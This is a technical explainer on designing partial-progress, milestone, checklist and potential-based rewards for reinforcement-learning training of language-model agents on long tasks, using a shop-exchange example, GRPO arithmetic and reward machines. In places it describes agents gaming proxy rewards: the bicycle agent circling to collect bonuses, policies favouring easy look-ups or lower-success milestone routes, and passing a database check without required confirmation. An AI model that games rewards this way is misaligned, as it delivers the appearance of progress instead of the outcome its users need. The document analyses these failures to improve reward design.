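# Milestone, partial-progress and checklist rewards for training AI agents on long tasks

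## What are partial-progress rewards, and why do long tasks seem to need them?

A partial-progress reward is a score that an AI agent can earn during training without fully completing its task. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The agents here are language models that use tools to run commands in a terminal, query databases, operate applications or search the web, often for dozens of steps. Many of these tasks end in a single pass-or-fail result, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests. An outcome reward records that result as 1 for full success and 0 for anything less, whereas a partial-progress reward also gives credit for completing part of the task.

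In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions between its start and completion. They surveyed 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents and found that, in both training and evaluation, a single pass/fail signal becomes less informative as the horizon grows, and researchers respond by creating denser signals. Much of the reason is arithmetic, as a small example shows.

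### An exchange in a shop

A customer asks an online shop to swap an office chair for the cheapest version. The agent has to look up the customer, fetch the order, find the replacement, and write the exchange into the shop's database. The retail half of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) consists of tasks like this, built around 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and the exchange tool takes an order number, the items to return, the items to send and a payment method. Under a written policy, the agent may exchange items only after the order has arrived, only once per order, and only for the same type of product.

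The steps depend on one another, so an agent cannot exchange an order it has not retrieved. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful attempts at these retail tasks contained a chain of five to eight necessary tool calls, and that the identifiers in the final database entry always came from earlier look-ups.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next output, given everything the agent has read and written so far. A turn is one output, usually a tool call or a message, together with the response that comes back. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the customer's first message to the end of the conversation. Rewards are numbers assigned to single turns or to the whole rollout. The return at a given turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn on, often with later ones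 discounted. If the only reward is an undiscounted 0 or 1 at the end, every turn in a rollout has the same return.

The benchmark's own reward is of that kind. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct end state and searches the agent's messages for any figures the customer needed. Both checks must succeed. An agent that finds the right customer, order and chair but charges the wrong card scores 0, the same as an agent that never looked anything up. Training on this domain still relies on the same binary database check in late 2026, for example in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), where a conversation can run to 45 agent messages.

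### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Most of the training methods at issue descend from Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy attempts the same task n times. Each rollout i receives a reward Rᵢ, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ),

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Where the advantage is positive, the update makes the tokens of that rollout more likely, and where it is negative, less likely. The group average stands in for the separate value model that older methods train to predict how well an attempt should go.

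If the agent tries the exchange eight times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. With only one success, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explore More, Drift Less* that a lone success among n attempts gets an advantage of √(n−1), so one lucky rollout can dominate what the group contributes.

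If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and the numerator is 0 for each one. The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations avoid dividing by zero by adding a tiny constant or by setting the advantage to zero. Because every advantage is exactly zero, a larger learning rate does not help. GRPO's objective also penalizes moving away from a reference model, and that penalty can still change the policy, but it carries no information about the shop. The advantages are zero whenever all the rewards in a group are identical, including when all eight rollouts succeed, though in that case the policy has less left to learn.

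How often does this happen? Suppose each rollout succeeds independently with probability p. All n succeed with probability pⁿ and all n fail with probability (1−p)ⁿ. These events exclude each other, so the chance of a group with at least one of each is

1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ.

Pu and colleagues use "signal coverage" to mean the probability that a group of rollouts includes both successes and failures. If each rollout has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The chance that all eight succeed is negligible, so coverage is about 34%. With 32 rollouts, the chance that all fail drops to about 19%, and coverage rises to about 81%.

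| Success rate per rollout | Informative groups, n = 8 | Informative groups, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Length matters because it lowers p. In *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) model a task as a chain of H steps. The policy gets each step right with probability ε and has no spare turns to retry, so it completes the task with probability ε^H. If ε is 60%, it completes a six-step task 4.7% of the time and a twelve-step task 0.2% of the time. Real agents can often repeat a failed look-up, so the chain exaggerates the fall, but success rates this low do occur. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,200 software tasks by difficulty for an eight-billion-parameter model. The two harder bands held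 2,858 of the tasks, and the model's initial success rates there averaged 0.5% and 0.2%.

The formula gives only a rough estimate. Rollouts of one task share a policy and a prompt, and any error in a success rate estimated from a small pilot run carries over into the result. A pool of mixed difficulty also produces fewer informative groups than its average success rate suggests, because coverage is a concave function of p. If half the tasks are impossible and half succeed 10% of the time, 28% of groups of eight are informative, compared with the 34% the formula gives for the average rate of 5%. In direct counts on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that an average of 42% of groups were silent in ordinary training, with swings between 10% and 90% from one iteration to the next.

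One option is to keep the reward unchanged and run more rollouts per task. Pu and colleagues did this with an outcome reward and groups of 32. When the success rate p is small, making a fraction τ of groups informative takes roughly ln(1−τ)/ln(1−p) rollouts per group. For 80% of groups to be informative, that is about 32 rollouts at a 5% success rate and about 320 at 0.5%. Hou and colleagues measured an average of 83.7 turns per software rollout with a nine-billion-parameter model, so 320 rollouts would take about 27,000 turns for a single task in a single update. That much computation is a reason to try to learn more from failed rollouts instead.

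### What partial credit looks like

Failed rollouts differ in how much of the task they complete. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that 39–47% of rollouts during GRPO training on ALFWorld completed at least one subgoal and then failed the task. The paper counts these as lost signal, which slightly overstates the problem, because a partly completed rollout still receives a negative advantage when its group contains a success. But a rollout that achieved nothing receives the same advantage, so the update makes the partly completed rollout's correct early steps less likely along with its mistake. The team's GRPO-trained model succeeded on 77% of short tasks and 54% of long ones.

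Hou and colleagues describe a starker case from software, in which an agent tried to fix a division-by-zero error in the Python library dask. Its patch passed all 471 existing regression tests and one of the two tests for the reported bug. The patch still scored 0, as did every other rollout in its group.

Designers have four main ways to give partial credit for an attempt like the shop agent's, which gets everything right except the card it charges.

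Milestones are intermediate events that count as progress. In the shop example, they could be finding the customer, fetching the order, finding the replacement and writing the correct exchange. Each adds a quarter of a point, so the agent earns 0.75 for reaching three of them. Wang and colleagues define a milestone as a function that takes the state before an action, the action, and the state after it, and returns 1 if that transition completes a subgoal. In ALFWorld, picking up the right object is a milestone. The first three shop milestones don't change the database, so the detector has to use the log of tool calls.

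A state check is a program that inspects the environment for a required condition. Five checks could test whether the order has the right status, the right item is being returned, the right chair is being sent, the right card is used for payment, and every other record is unchanged. An agent that passes four of them would earn 0.8. Zhou and colleagues built a similar reward by replacing the all-or-nothing database comparison with a continuous score over individual fields.

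Checklists can reward behavior that a database doesn't record. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) have a language model write yes-or-no questions for each stage of a conversation. Each question has a weight, conditions for passing and failing, and a list of other items that must come first. A second model acts as judge. For the exchange, the items might be that the agent verified the customer's identity (weight 0.2), chose a suitable chair (0.2), obtained confirmation before writing to the database (0.3) and used the payment method the customer named (0.3). An agent that missed one of the 0.3 items would score 0.7. The confirmation item is useful because, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can pass their database check without getting the confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

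When the agent writes code, the natural partial-progress reward is the share of tests the code passes. Suppose the agent must write a script that handles exchanges, and the developer runs it on four cases: an ordinary exchange, an order still in transit, an order that the shop has already exchanged once, and a request to swap a chair for a lamp. A script that handles three correctly earns 0.75. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) uses this kind of score, but sets the whole reward to zero if any test of existing behaviour fails. Otherwise, a solution that meets 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25.

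The agent with the wrong card thus earns 0.75, 0.8 or 0.7 for the same conversation, depending on how the designer divided the task and weighted the parts. Nothing in the shop itself determines which division or weights to use.

With partial credit, a group in which every attempt fails can still produce a training signal. If eight exchanges all fail, with milestone scores of 0.75 for two of them, 0.5 for two and 0.25 for four, the mean is 0.44 and the advantages are about +1.5, +0.3 and −0.9. Training then reinforces four of the failures. *CoRPO* (2025) treats this as a defect of GRPO, arguing that an incorrect rollout should never get a positive learning signal merely for being less bad than the others in its group. But when advantages are measured from the group mean, a group without successes always gives either a positive advantage to at least one failure or zero to all of them.

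The extra reward helps only if it differs between rollouts. *RLVP* (2026) uses four failed attempts at one bug fix to show that an extra signal is useful to the extent that it varies where the outcome doesn't, in states the policy can reach. If all eight shop agents fetch the order and then get stuck, they all score 0.5, and the group still provides no training signal.

### Grading and placement

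"Denser reward" can refer to two independent design choices, how finely to grade a rollout and which turns receive the resulting credit. Zhang and colleagues call these criteria granularity and assignment granularity.

| | Credit to every turn | Credit to particular turns |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail grading | 1 for a perfect exchange, otherwise 0, shared by all turns | The same 1 or 0, on the turn that writes the exchange |
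| Finer grading | 0.75 for three of four milestones, shared by all turns | 0.25 on each turn that reaches a milestone |

By default, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this happens when the reward comes only at the end and there is no discounting. The method can therefore rank rollouts against each other but cannot distinguish useful turns from useless ones within a rollout. A graded outcome, meaning a partial score computed once at the end, does not change this. *DeepSeekMath* already included an alternative in which a model scores each reasoning step, the method normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

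If all eight attempts in a group fail and each has an advantage of zero, a scheme that only redistributes the advantage among turns still gives every turn zero. Only grading the failures by how much they got right can produce a training signal from such a group. Placing rewards at particular turns addresses a different problem, in which a correct look-up is penalized along with a later wrong payment.

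The kind of check also limits which steps can earn credit. In the retail tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that the database score changed on only one turn, the final write, in 98% of rollouts. Looking up a customer doesn't change any records, so a rule that rewards only the turns that improve the database gives no credit for look-ups, even though the agent can't complete the exchange without them.

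Partial credit is a proxy for success, however it is graded and wherever it is placed, so an agent can earn it while the customer still has the wrong chair. Training optimises what the designer rewards. If three look-ups are easier to learn than one correct exchange, the policy may become very good at look-ups without learning to complete the exchange.

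## When do intermediate rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

This problem appeared in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Klassen (2016) describes in lecture slides on reward shaping, the practice of adding guiding rewards to a task's own reward. They rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the start. In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gives +2 and a step back −1, so an agent that goes back and forth collects more reward the longer it avoids the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step back removes this gain.

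### The theorem and its assumptions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned that balance into a general rule. They give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ earns the task's own reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for every turn the agent waits for it. The added reward is generally positive when the agent moves to a more promising state and negative when it moves back. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

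The task must be a Markov decision process, meaning the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of what happens next. The shop agent's state must therefore include both the conversation so far and the database. The potential is fixed before training and depends only on the state. If γ is below 1, the potentials must be bounded. If γ equals 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state after which no reward follows.

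Milestones fit this form if the state records which ones the agent has reached. In one test problem from the 1999 paper, an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5)·t, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal. Collecting a flag raises the potential by t/5.

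Ng and colleagues also prove that adding a difference of potentials and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task. For any other bonus, there is some task in which it leads the agent to a suboptimal policy, but it may still be harmless in the task at hand. Suppose the shop agent gets a one-time bonus for fetching the order, and the policy with the highest success rate fetches it in every conversation. That policy stays optimal because no other policy can succeed more often or earn a larger bonus.

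### Why the extra rewards cancel

The proof that potential-based rewards are safe takes one line of algebra. Let a rollout pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₘ, and let G be its discounted return from the task's own rewards. The shaping rewards add

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵐ⁻¹(γΦ(sₘ) − Φ(sₘ₋₁)).

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does the term for every other intermediate state. What remains is

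shaped return = G + γᵐΦ(sₘ) − Φ(s₀).

The term γᵐΦ(sₘ) shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, and in a task that ends, the designer makes it zero by setting the potential of the final state to zero. The shaped return is therefore G − Φ(s₀) in both cases. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount.

This preserves the whole ranking of policies from a given start, not only the best policy. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. Among the policies that a particular language model can represent, the best one stays the best.

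In the shop, the potential could be 0 at the start, 0.25 once the agent has found the customer, 0.5 once it has fetched the order, 0.75 once it has found the replacement, and 0 when the conversation ends. The agent receives 0.25 three times and loses 0.75 on the last turn, so its total is 1 if it charges the right card and 0 if it charges the wrong one. Under the milestone scheme, it would have kept 0.75 even after charging the wrong card.

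### Two routes to the same goal

Suppose a task allows two routes. Route A always passes two milestones and then succeeds 30% of the time. Route B passes no milestones and succeeds 60% of the time.

| Reward | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Success plus 0.2 per milestone | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The same 0.2 steps as a potential that ends at zero | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.6 |

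With the bonuses, a policy that takes route A with probability q earns an average reward of 0.6 + 0.1q and succeeds with probability 0.6 − 0.3q. Training that raises the average reward also raises q, so the success rate can fall from 60% to 30% as the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

Route A wins only if the bonus exceeds 0.15 per milestone. At 0.1, route A totals 0.5 and the better route totals 0.6. A designer who knew both success rates could choose a safe bonus, but would hardly need training to find the better route. The potential version keeps the better route ahead at any bonus size.

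*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving a milestone bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which rollouts the agent prefers. Bonuses given on every step are riskier because they can favour longer rollouts or delay the end of a rollout.

### The potential at the end

The bonus scheme and the potential differ only in the 0.4 subtracted on route A's last turn. If the final state kept a potential of 0.4, route A would score 0.7 again. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that the original treatment left open what the final state's potential should be. Ng and colleagues had covered the shaping reward for actions taken in a goal state, but that state's potential also affects the reward for arriving there.

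His counterexample has two end states. One pays 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other pays 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending that pays 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. An undiscounted task with a single end state would not have this problem, because every rollout would gain the same final potential. But agent tasks have many endings, including a correct exchange, a wrong one and a conversation that hits the turn limit.

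Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero at whatever state a rollout stops in. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in rollouts that continue past it. Leaving out the last shaping reward is not enough, because the sum then ends at the second-to-last state and the agent keeps that state's potential. In the shop, the agent with the wrong card would again keep its 0.75. Giving all endings the same non-zero potential c also fails if there is discounting. The leftover γᵐc depends on the length of the rollout, so a positive c rewards finishing early and a negative c rewards stalling.

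### A head start for the learner

Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it can change how an agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that in Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates. Q-learning stores an estimate of the return from each action in each state and corrects it after every move. The paper compares a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. Given the same experience, both make identical corrections. Their estimates differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in that state, so both learners behave identically under any rule that chooses actions by the differences between estimates, as nearly all the usual rules do.

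A good potential therefore works like a good initial estimate of each state's value. The ideal potential is the state's true value, meaning the highest expected return achievable from it. With this potential, the best action in each state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can identify the best action by looking one step ahead.

A badly chosen potential has the same effect as starting the learner with bad value estimates. Wiewiora warns that if these estimates are too low, the learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic tasks, optimistic initial estimates reduce this to polynomial time.

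### Potentials that change during training

A fixed potential can't take in anything learned along the way, which is a drawback if a vision-language model or another trained estimator supplies it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential may change during training if the agent uses each state's value at the time of the visit:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

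where t and t′ are the times of arrival at s and s′. The agent then gives up on leaving a state exactly the value it gained on arriving there, and the sum collapses as before. The potential doesn't even have to settle down, and the paper's own demonstrations include random potentials that never do. What no longer holds is Wiewiora's equivalence, since no initial estimate can anticipate later changes.

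Two papers from 2026 disagree on how far this guarantee extends. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, argue that a language model's progress scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the optimal policies, provided the scores are bounded and used as a potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, accepts the guarantee if the potential depends only on the training step, or on a summary of the agent's information that evolves as a Markov process. If the potential depends on the learner's parameters, policy or stored data, he argues that the guarantee applies only to a larger process that includes the learner and should not be claimed for the original task.

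Checking which terms cancel can settle part of the disagreement. In the algorithm of Hounwanou and colleagues, a language model proposes a list of subgoals and scores progress on the current one. Each reward compares two states under the same subgoal, and the algorithm switches to the next subgoal only afterwards. Suppose the agent completes a subgoal and the state it reaches scores 1 on that subgoal but 0 on the next. The reward for reaching that state adds 1, and the reward for leaving it subtracts 0. Apart from scaling and discounting, the agent therefore keeps a full point for each subgoal, which makes this a milestone bonus. The terms would cancel again if the algorithm scored the state the agent reaches against the new subgoal.

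Their numerical test also leaves a non-zero potential at the end. With a potential of 1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, the reported value of the best two-step policy is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71. With a final potential of zero, it would be −0.1. The correct policy still ranked first in this three-state task, but Grześ's counterexample shows that a non-zero final potential can change which policy ranks first.

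Bahrpeyma describes a related bookkeeping error in systems that reuse old data. If a program recomputes the arrival value with a newer estimator but keeps the recorded departure value, the two no longer match. Recomputing both with the same version of the estimator gives a valid fixed potential, though the shaped problem then changes each time the estimator does. Matching the values is easy when the system trains on fresh groups of rollouts, because the developer can freeze the estimator while it scores a batch, score each state once and use that number for both arrival and departure.

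### What happens in GRPO

*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) trains a controller that steers a frozen language model through operations such as retrieving, checking and revising. It proves the undiscounted version of the theorem for this setting, showing that a potential that ends at zero lowers every policy's expected return by the same constant. But its training method, like GRPO, also subtracts the average return for the same task from each rollout's return. This removes the constant, so the potential no longer affects the return used for training.

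In GRPO the argument runs as follows. All n rollouts in a group start from the same state s₀. Without discounting, and with a final potential of zero, rollout i has the shaped return Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ − Φ(s₀). The group mean falls by Φ(s₀) as well, and the standard deviation stays the same. Hence

Aᵢ′ = ((Rᵢ − Φ(s₀)) − (mean(R) − Φ(s₀))) / std(R) = Aᵢ.

Every advantage stays the same, however good or bad the potential is. If all eight shop agents fail, their shaped returns are all −Φ(s₀), so their advantages are all zero and the group gives no learning signal, just as with the outcome reward alone.

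Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only if it uses the same discount as the return. If a designer uses γ = 0.95 in the shaping formula but adds up the rewards without discounting, each intermediate state incurs a penalty of 0.05 times its potential. An agent that spends 20 turns at a potential of 0.75 then loses 0.75, so the reward discourages careful work close to the goal.

Shaping does have an effect if each turn gets its own return, counted from that turn onwards. In the undiscounted case, the return from turn t becomes Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), where Gₜ is the unshaped return from that turn. Here the potential acts as a baseline, a number that training subtracts from the return to reduce noise. It depends on the state but not on the action chosen there, so its average contribution to the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, is

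Φ(s) · Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Φ(s) · ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = Φ(s) · ∇1 = 0,

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The expected update is the same as without shaping, and a potential close to the expected return makes individual updates less noisy. This is the job of the value model that GRPO leaves out. The zero is exact for the plain policy gradient, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its clipping of large updates disturb it.

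With the shop potentials, the four turns of a successful rollout have returns of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The turns of the rollout with the wrong card have returns of 0, −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75. The wrong payment rightly gets the largest penalty, but the correct search for a replacement just before it still gets −0.5. Only averaging over many rollouts, some of them successful, corrects this. If the policy has no chance of success, the penalties average out to no update. Q-learning can benefit from a potential earlier because each of its updates uses only one step. It can learn from the reward for reaching a better state before it learns about the deduction at the end that cancels it.

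Some methods reward a step for progress without subtracting that reward later. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) trains models to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. In a failed proof, each step before the first error gets one fixed score, and the error and every step after it get another. The method subtracts the group's average success from these scores and adds the result to the GRPO advantage at the start of each step. When every proof in the group fails, that average is zero, so the step scores still affect training.

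Kim and Yun interpret their method as a discrete approximation of potential-based shaping, with the chance of completing the proof as the potential. But they don't sum rewards across steps into returns, which they found unstable in training, so the intermediate potentials don't cancel. Lean can accept a step that brings the proof no closer to completion, so a positive score for accepted steps could reinforce unnecessary steps. Training still raised one model's score on the MiniF2F benchmark from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem, and training with step-level scores beat outcome-only training in most settings.

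Partial credit therefore changes the objective if a failed rollout keeps it and it changes that rollout's whole-rollout advantage. This applies to both the 0.75 for three milestones and the share of tests passed. Whether the best policy stays the same depends on the task. If full success scores 1 and every failure scores less, a policy that always succeeds remains optimal because nothing can score higher. If no available policy always succeeds, partial credit can change which one ranks first. When route A's failures score 0.4 for their two milestones, it averages 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, still below route B's 0.6. When they score 0.5, it averages 0.65 and ranks above route B. If milestone bonuses are added on top of the success reward, even a policy that always succeeds may not be optimal. A route that passes both milestones and succeeds 80% of the time would score 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, more than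 a route that always succeeds but passes no milestones.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, training may not find that policy, or find it any sooner. Bahrpeyma explains that the theorems answer whether shaping is safe, under their stated conditions, but he finds only partial results on whether it helps. One line of work he reviews relates learning time to the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward, and another proves that particular shaping rewards reduce the experience an exploring agent needs. He also cites neural network experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning, although in theory the constant should make no meaningful difference.

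Limited training can therefore produce different policies with and without a valid potential. It can also succeed with rewards that are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a language model wrote reward functions for small grid puzzles without keeping to the potential form. In a puzzle where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% after the language model revised its rewards in response to training diagnostics. In a puzzle that involves avoiding lava, its unrevised rewards lowered the average success rate from 64% to 38%, with large differences between runs.

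### Other ways to preserve the optimum

Later methods try to add arbitrary bonuses, especially bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states, without changing the best policy. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such bonuses into potential form. The simplest version adds the bonuses throughout the episode, then subtracts their total, adjusted for discounting, from the reward on the last step. This requires episodes that end and bonuses that do not depend on later actions. A more general version, Generalized Reward Matching, can subtract each bonus after a chosen delay.

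*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that goes beyond the potential form. ADOPS uses learned estimates of the task return and the bonus return to adjust a bonus only where it would change which action looks best. The total bonus can then depend on what the agent does, which a potential that ends at zero never allows. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with extremely rare rewards, ADOPS outperformed an agent trained with an ordinary exploration bonus, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged, while the earlier optimum-preserving methods all failed to do so.

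None of this carries over easily to GRPO. Bonuses that are subtracted again later in the rollout cancel in GRPO's whole-rollout advantages, as potentials do, and ADOPS needs value estimates that GRPO doesn't have. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, another of the methods in that comparison, is easier to adapt. It keeps the bonus but reduces its weight linearly to zero before training ends, so groups in which every rollout fails can provide a signal early on, and only the task's own reward counts later. The agent then needs enough training time to unlearn any bad behavior it learned from the bonus. But if the policy takes route A in every rollout by then, no group contains an attempt at route B, and GRPO can't learn from the outcome reward that B is better.

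## How can ordered or branching milestones be written as a reward?

A potential can reward milestones in order only if the state records which ones the agent has already reached. Suppose the shop agent must get the customer's confirmation before it records an exchange in the database. The database before the write and the tool call are the same whether or not the customer has agreed, but the write deserves a reward only if the customer has. Otherwise, it breaks the shop's policy. Researchers call such a reward non-Markovian because it depends on the history as well as the current database and action.

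The full conversation contains the missing information, but a designer can't assign a reward to every possible conversation. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a compact alternative. A reward machine is a finite automaton (a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them) that keeps only the part of the history that affects the reward.

After each turn, event detectors report which of a list of named events have just happened. If u is the machine's current state and σ is the set of reported events, the machine computes

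u′ = δᵤ(u, σ) and r = δᵣ(u, σ),

where u′ is its next state and r is the reward. The policy receives the machine state along with its usual input. Given both, the reward no longer depends on anything earlier, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods and the shaping theorem apply again. A more general version outputs a reward function instead of a number, which lets a designer penalize, for example, the force a robot uses.

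### A machine for the exchange

The shop machine begins in the Start state. It moves to Order when the agent fetches the right order, and to Replacement when the agent finds the cheapest chair. The agent may then ask for confirmation or first look up the customer's saved cards, which moves the machine to an optional state called Cards. Either way, the machine moves to Confirmed when the customer agrees.

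If the agent writes the correct exchange in Confirmed, the machine moves to Done and gives a reward of 1. Any other write to the database, or a write from an earlier state, moves it to Failed and gives a reward of 0. Events without a rule do not change its state. Unlike the benchmark's database check, this machine fails an agent that writes the correct exchange without asking first.

### Automated shaping

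This machine still pays only for full success, but its structure shows how far each state is from the end. Toro Icarte and colleagues turn that into a potential without running the agent. They treat the machine as a small task of its own, in which any event can be triggered in one step, and compute each state's value by value iteration. Every value starts at 0, and the program repeatedly applies

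v(u) ← max over σ of [δᵣ(u, σ) + γv(u′)]

until nothing changes. With γ = 0.9, Confirmed gets 1, because the correct write pays 1 immediately. Replacement and Cards are one event further from the end and get 0.9. Order gets 0.81, Start gets 0.729, and the two end states stay at 0. The discount has to be below 1, since otherwise all five unfinished states would get a value of 1.

The paper then sets Φ(u) = −v(u), so each transition adds v(u) − 0.9v(u′) to the reward. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents that act on images, uses the positive value instead. It also discounts more heavily per machine transition than per agent step, because one transition usually takes many steps. It discounts the final reward in the same way. With factors of 0.9 per machine transition and 0.99 per turn, the shop's potentials run from 0.656 in Start to 0.9 in Confirmed.

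| What happens in the turn | Reward with Φ = −v | Reward with Φ = +v |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fetches the order | 0 | +0.066 |
| Agent finds the replacement | 0 | +0.073 |
| Customer confirms, without a card look-up | 0 | +0.081 |
| Agent looks up the saved cards | +0.09 | −0.008 |
| No event, in Start | +0.073 | −0.007 |
| Wrong write, in Start | +0.73 | −0.66 |
| Wrong write, in Confirmed | +1 | −0.90 |
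| Correct exchange, in Confirmed | +2 | +0.10 |

The totals in the middle column are right, even though progress earns no reward and a wrong write earns up to 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that their agent gets a positive reward for bad endings. An agent that fails on its first turn collects 0.729, and one that stalls forever collects 0.0729 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.729. One that succeeds in four turns collects 0.9³ × 2 = 1.458, which is its own discounted return of 0.729 plus the 0.729 that the other two agents collect.

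In the right-hand column, progress earns small gains and a wrong write brings a loss that takes them back, which is closer to what a designer would expect from a milestone reward. The choice of column doesn't affect GRPO's whole-rollout advantages, because both potentials cancel there, but it matters if a method credits each turn with its own immediate reward. In both columns, the optional card look-up earns the same as an uneventful turn in Replacement, so the agent gains nothing from the look-up itself.

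### Reusing a turn for every machine state

Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to learn more from each step. Suppose the shop agent writes the correct exchange before asking the customer. The machine moves from Replacement to Failed and gives a reward of 0. Under the same rules, that write would have given a reward of 1 in Confirmed. The program can work out the next state and reward for all five unfinished states, so one real turn yields five training examples. They call this counterfactual experience. Q-learning can use all five examples, and in small tasks with its estimates stored in a table, it still converges to an optimal policy if every combination of state and action keeps occurring.

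This works because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that a different policy chose. Each update needs only a state, an action, a reward and a next state. GRPO needs complete rollouts from a recent version of the policy, and a counterfactual turn has no rollout before or after it. If the prompt includes the machine state, changing that state also changes how likely the model was to write the turn's tokens.

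A language-model agent poses a further difficulty. In a grid world, an agent's position doesn't show whether it picked up coffee earlier, so "same position, but with coffee" is a situation that can occur. The shop agent's input is the conversation, so "same conversation, but the customer has confirmed" contradicts what the agent reads. Training on it would prepare the agent for a situation it will never meet.

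### Results on grids and simulated robots

The paper's office grid has four tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail without stepping on decorations. Over 60 runs, Q-learning with counterfactual experience quickly learned to solve all four optimally and easily outperformed Q-learning that only received the machine state as an extra input. The gap was larger on a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, where rewards are rarer.

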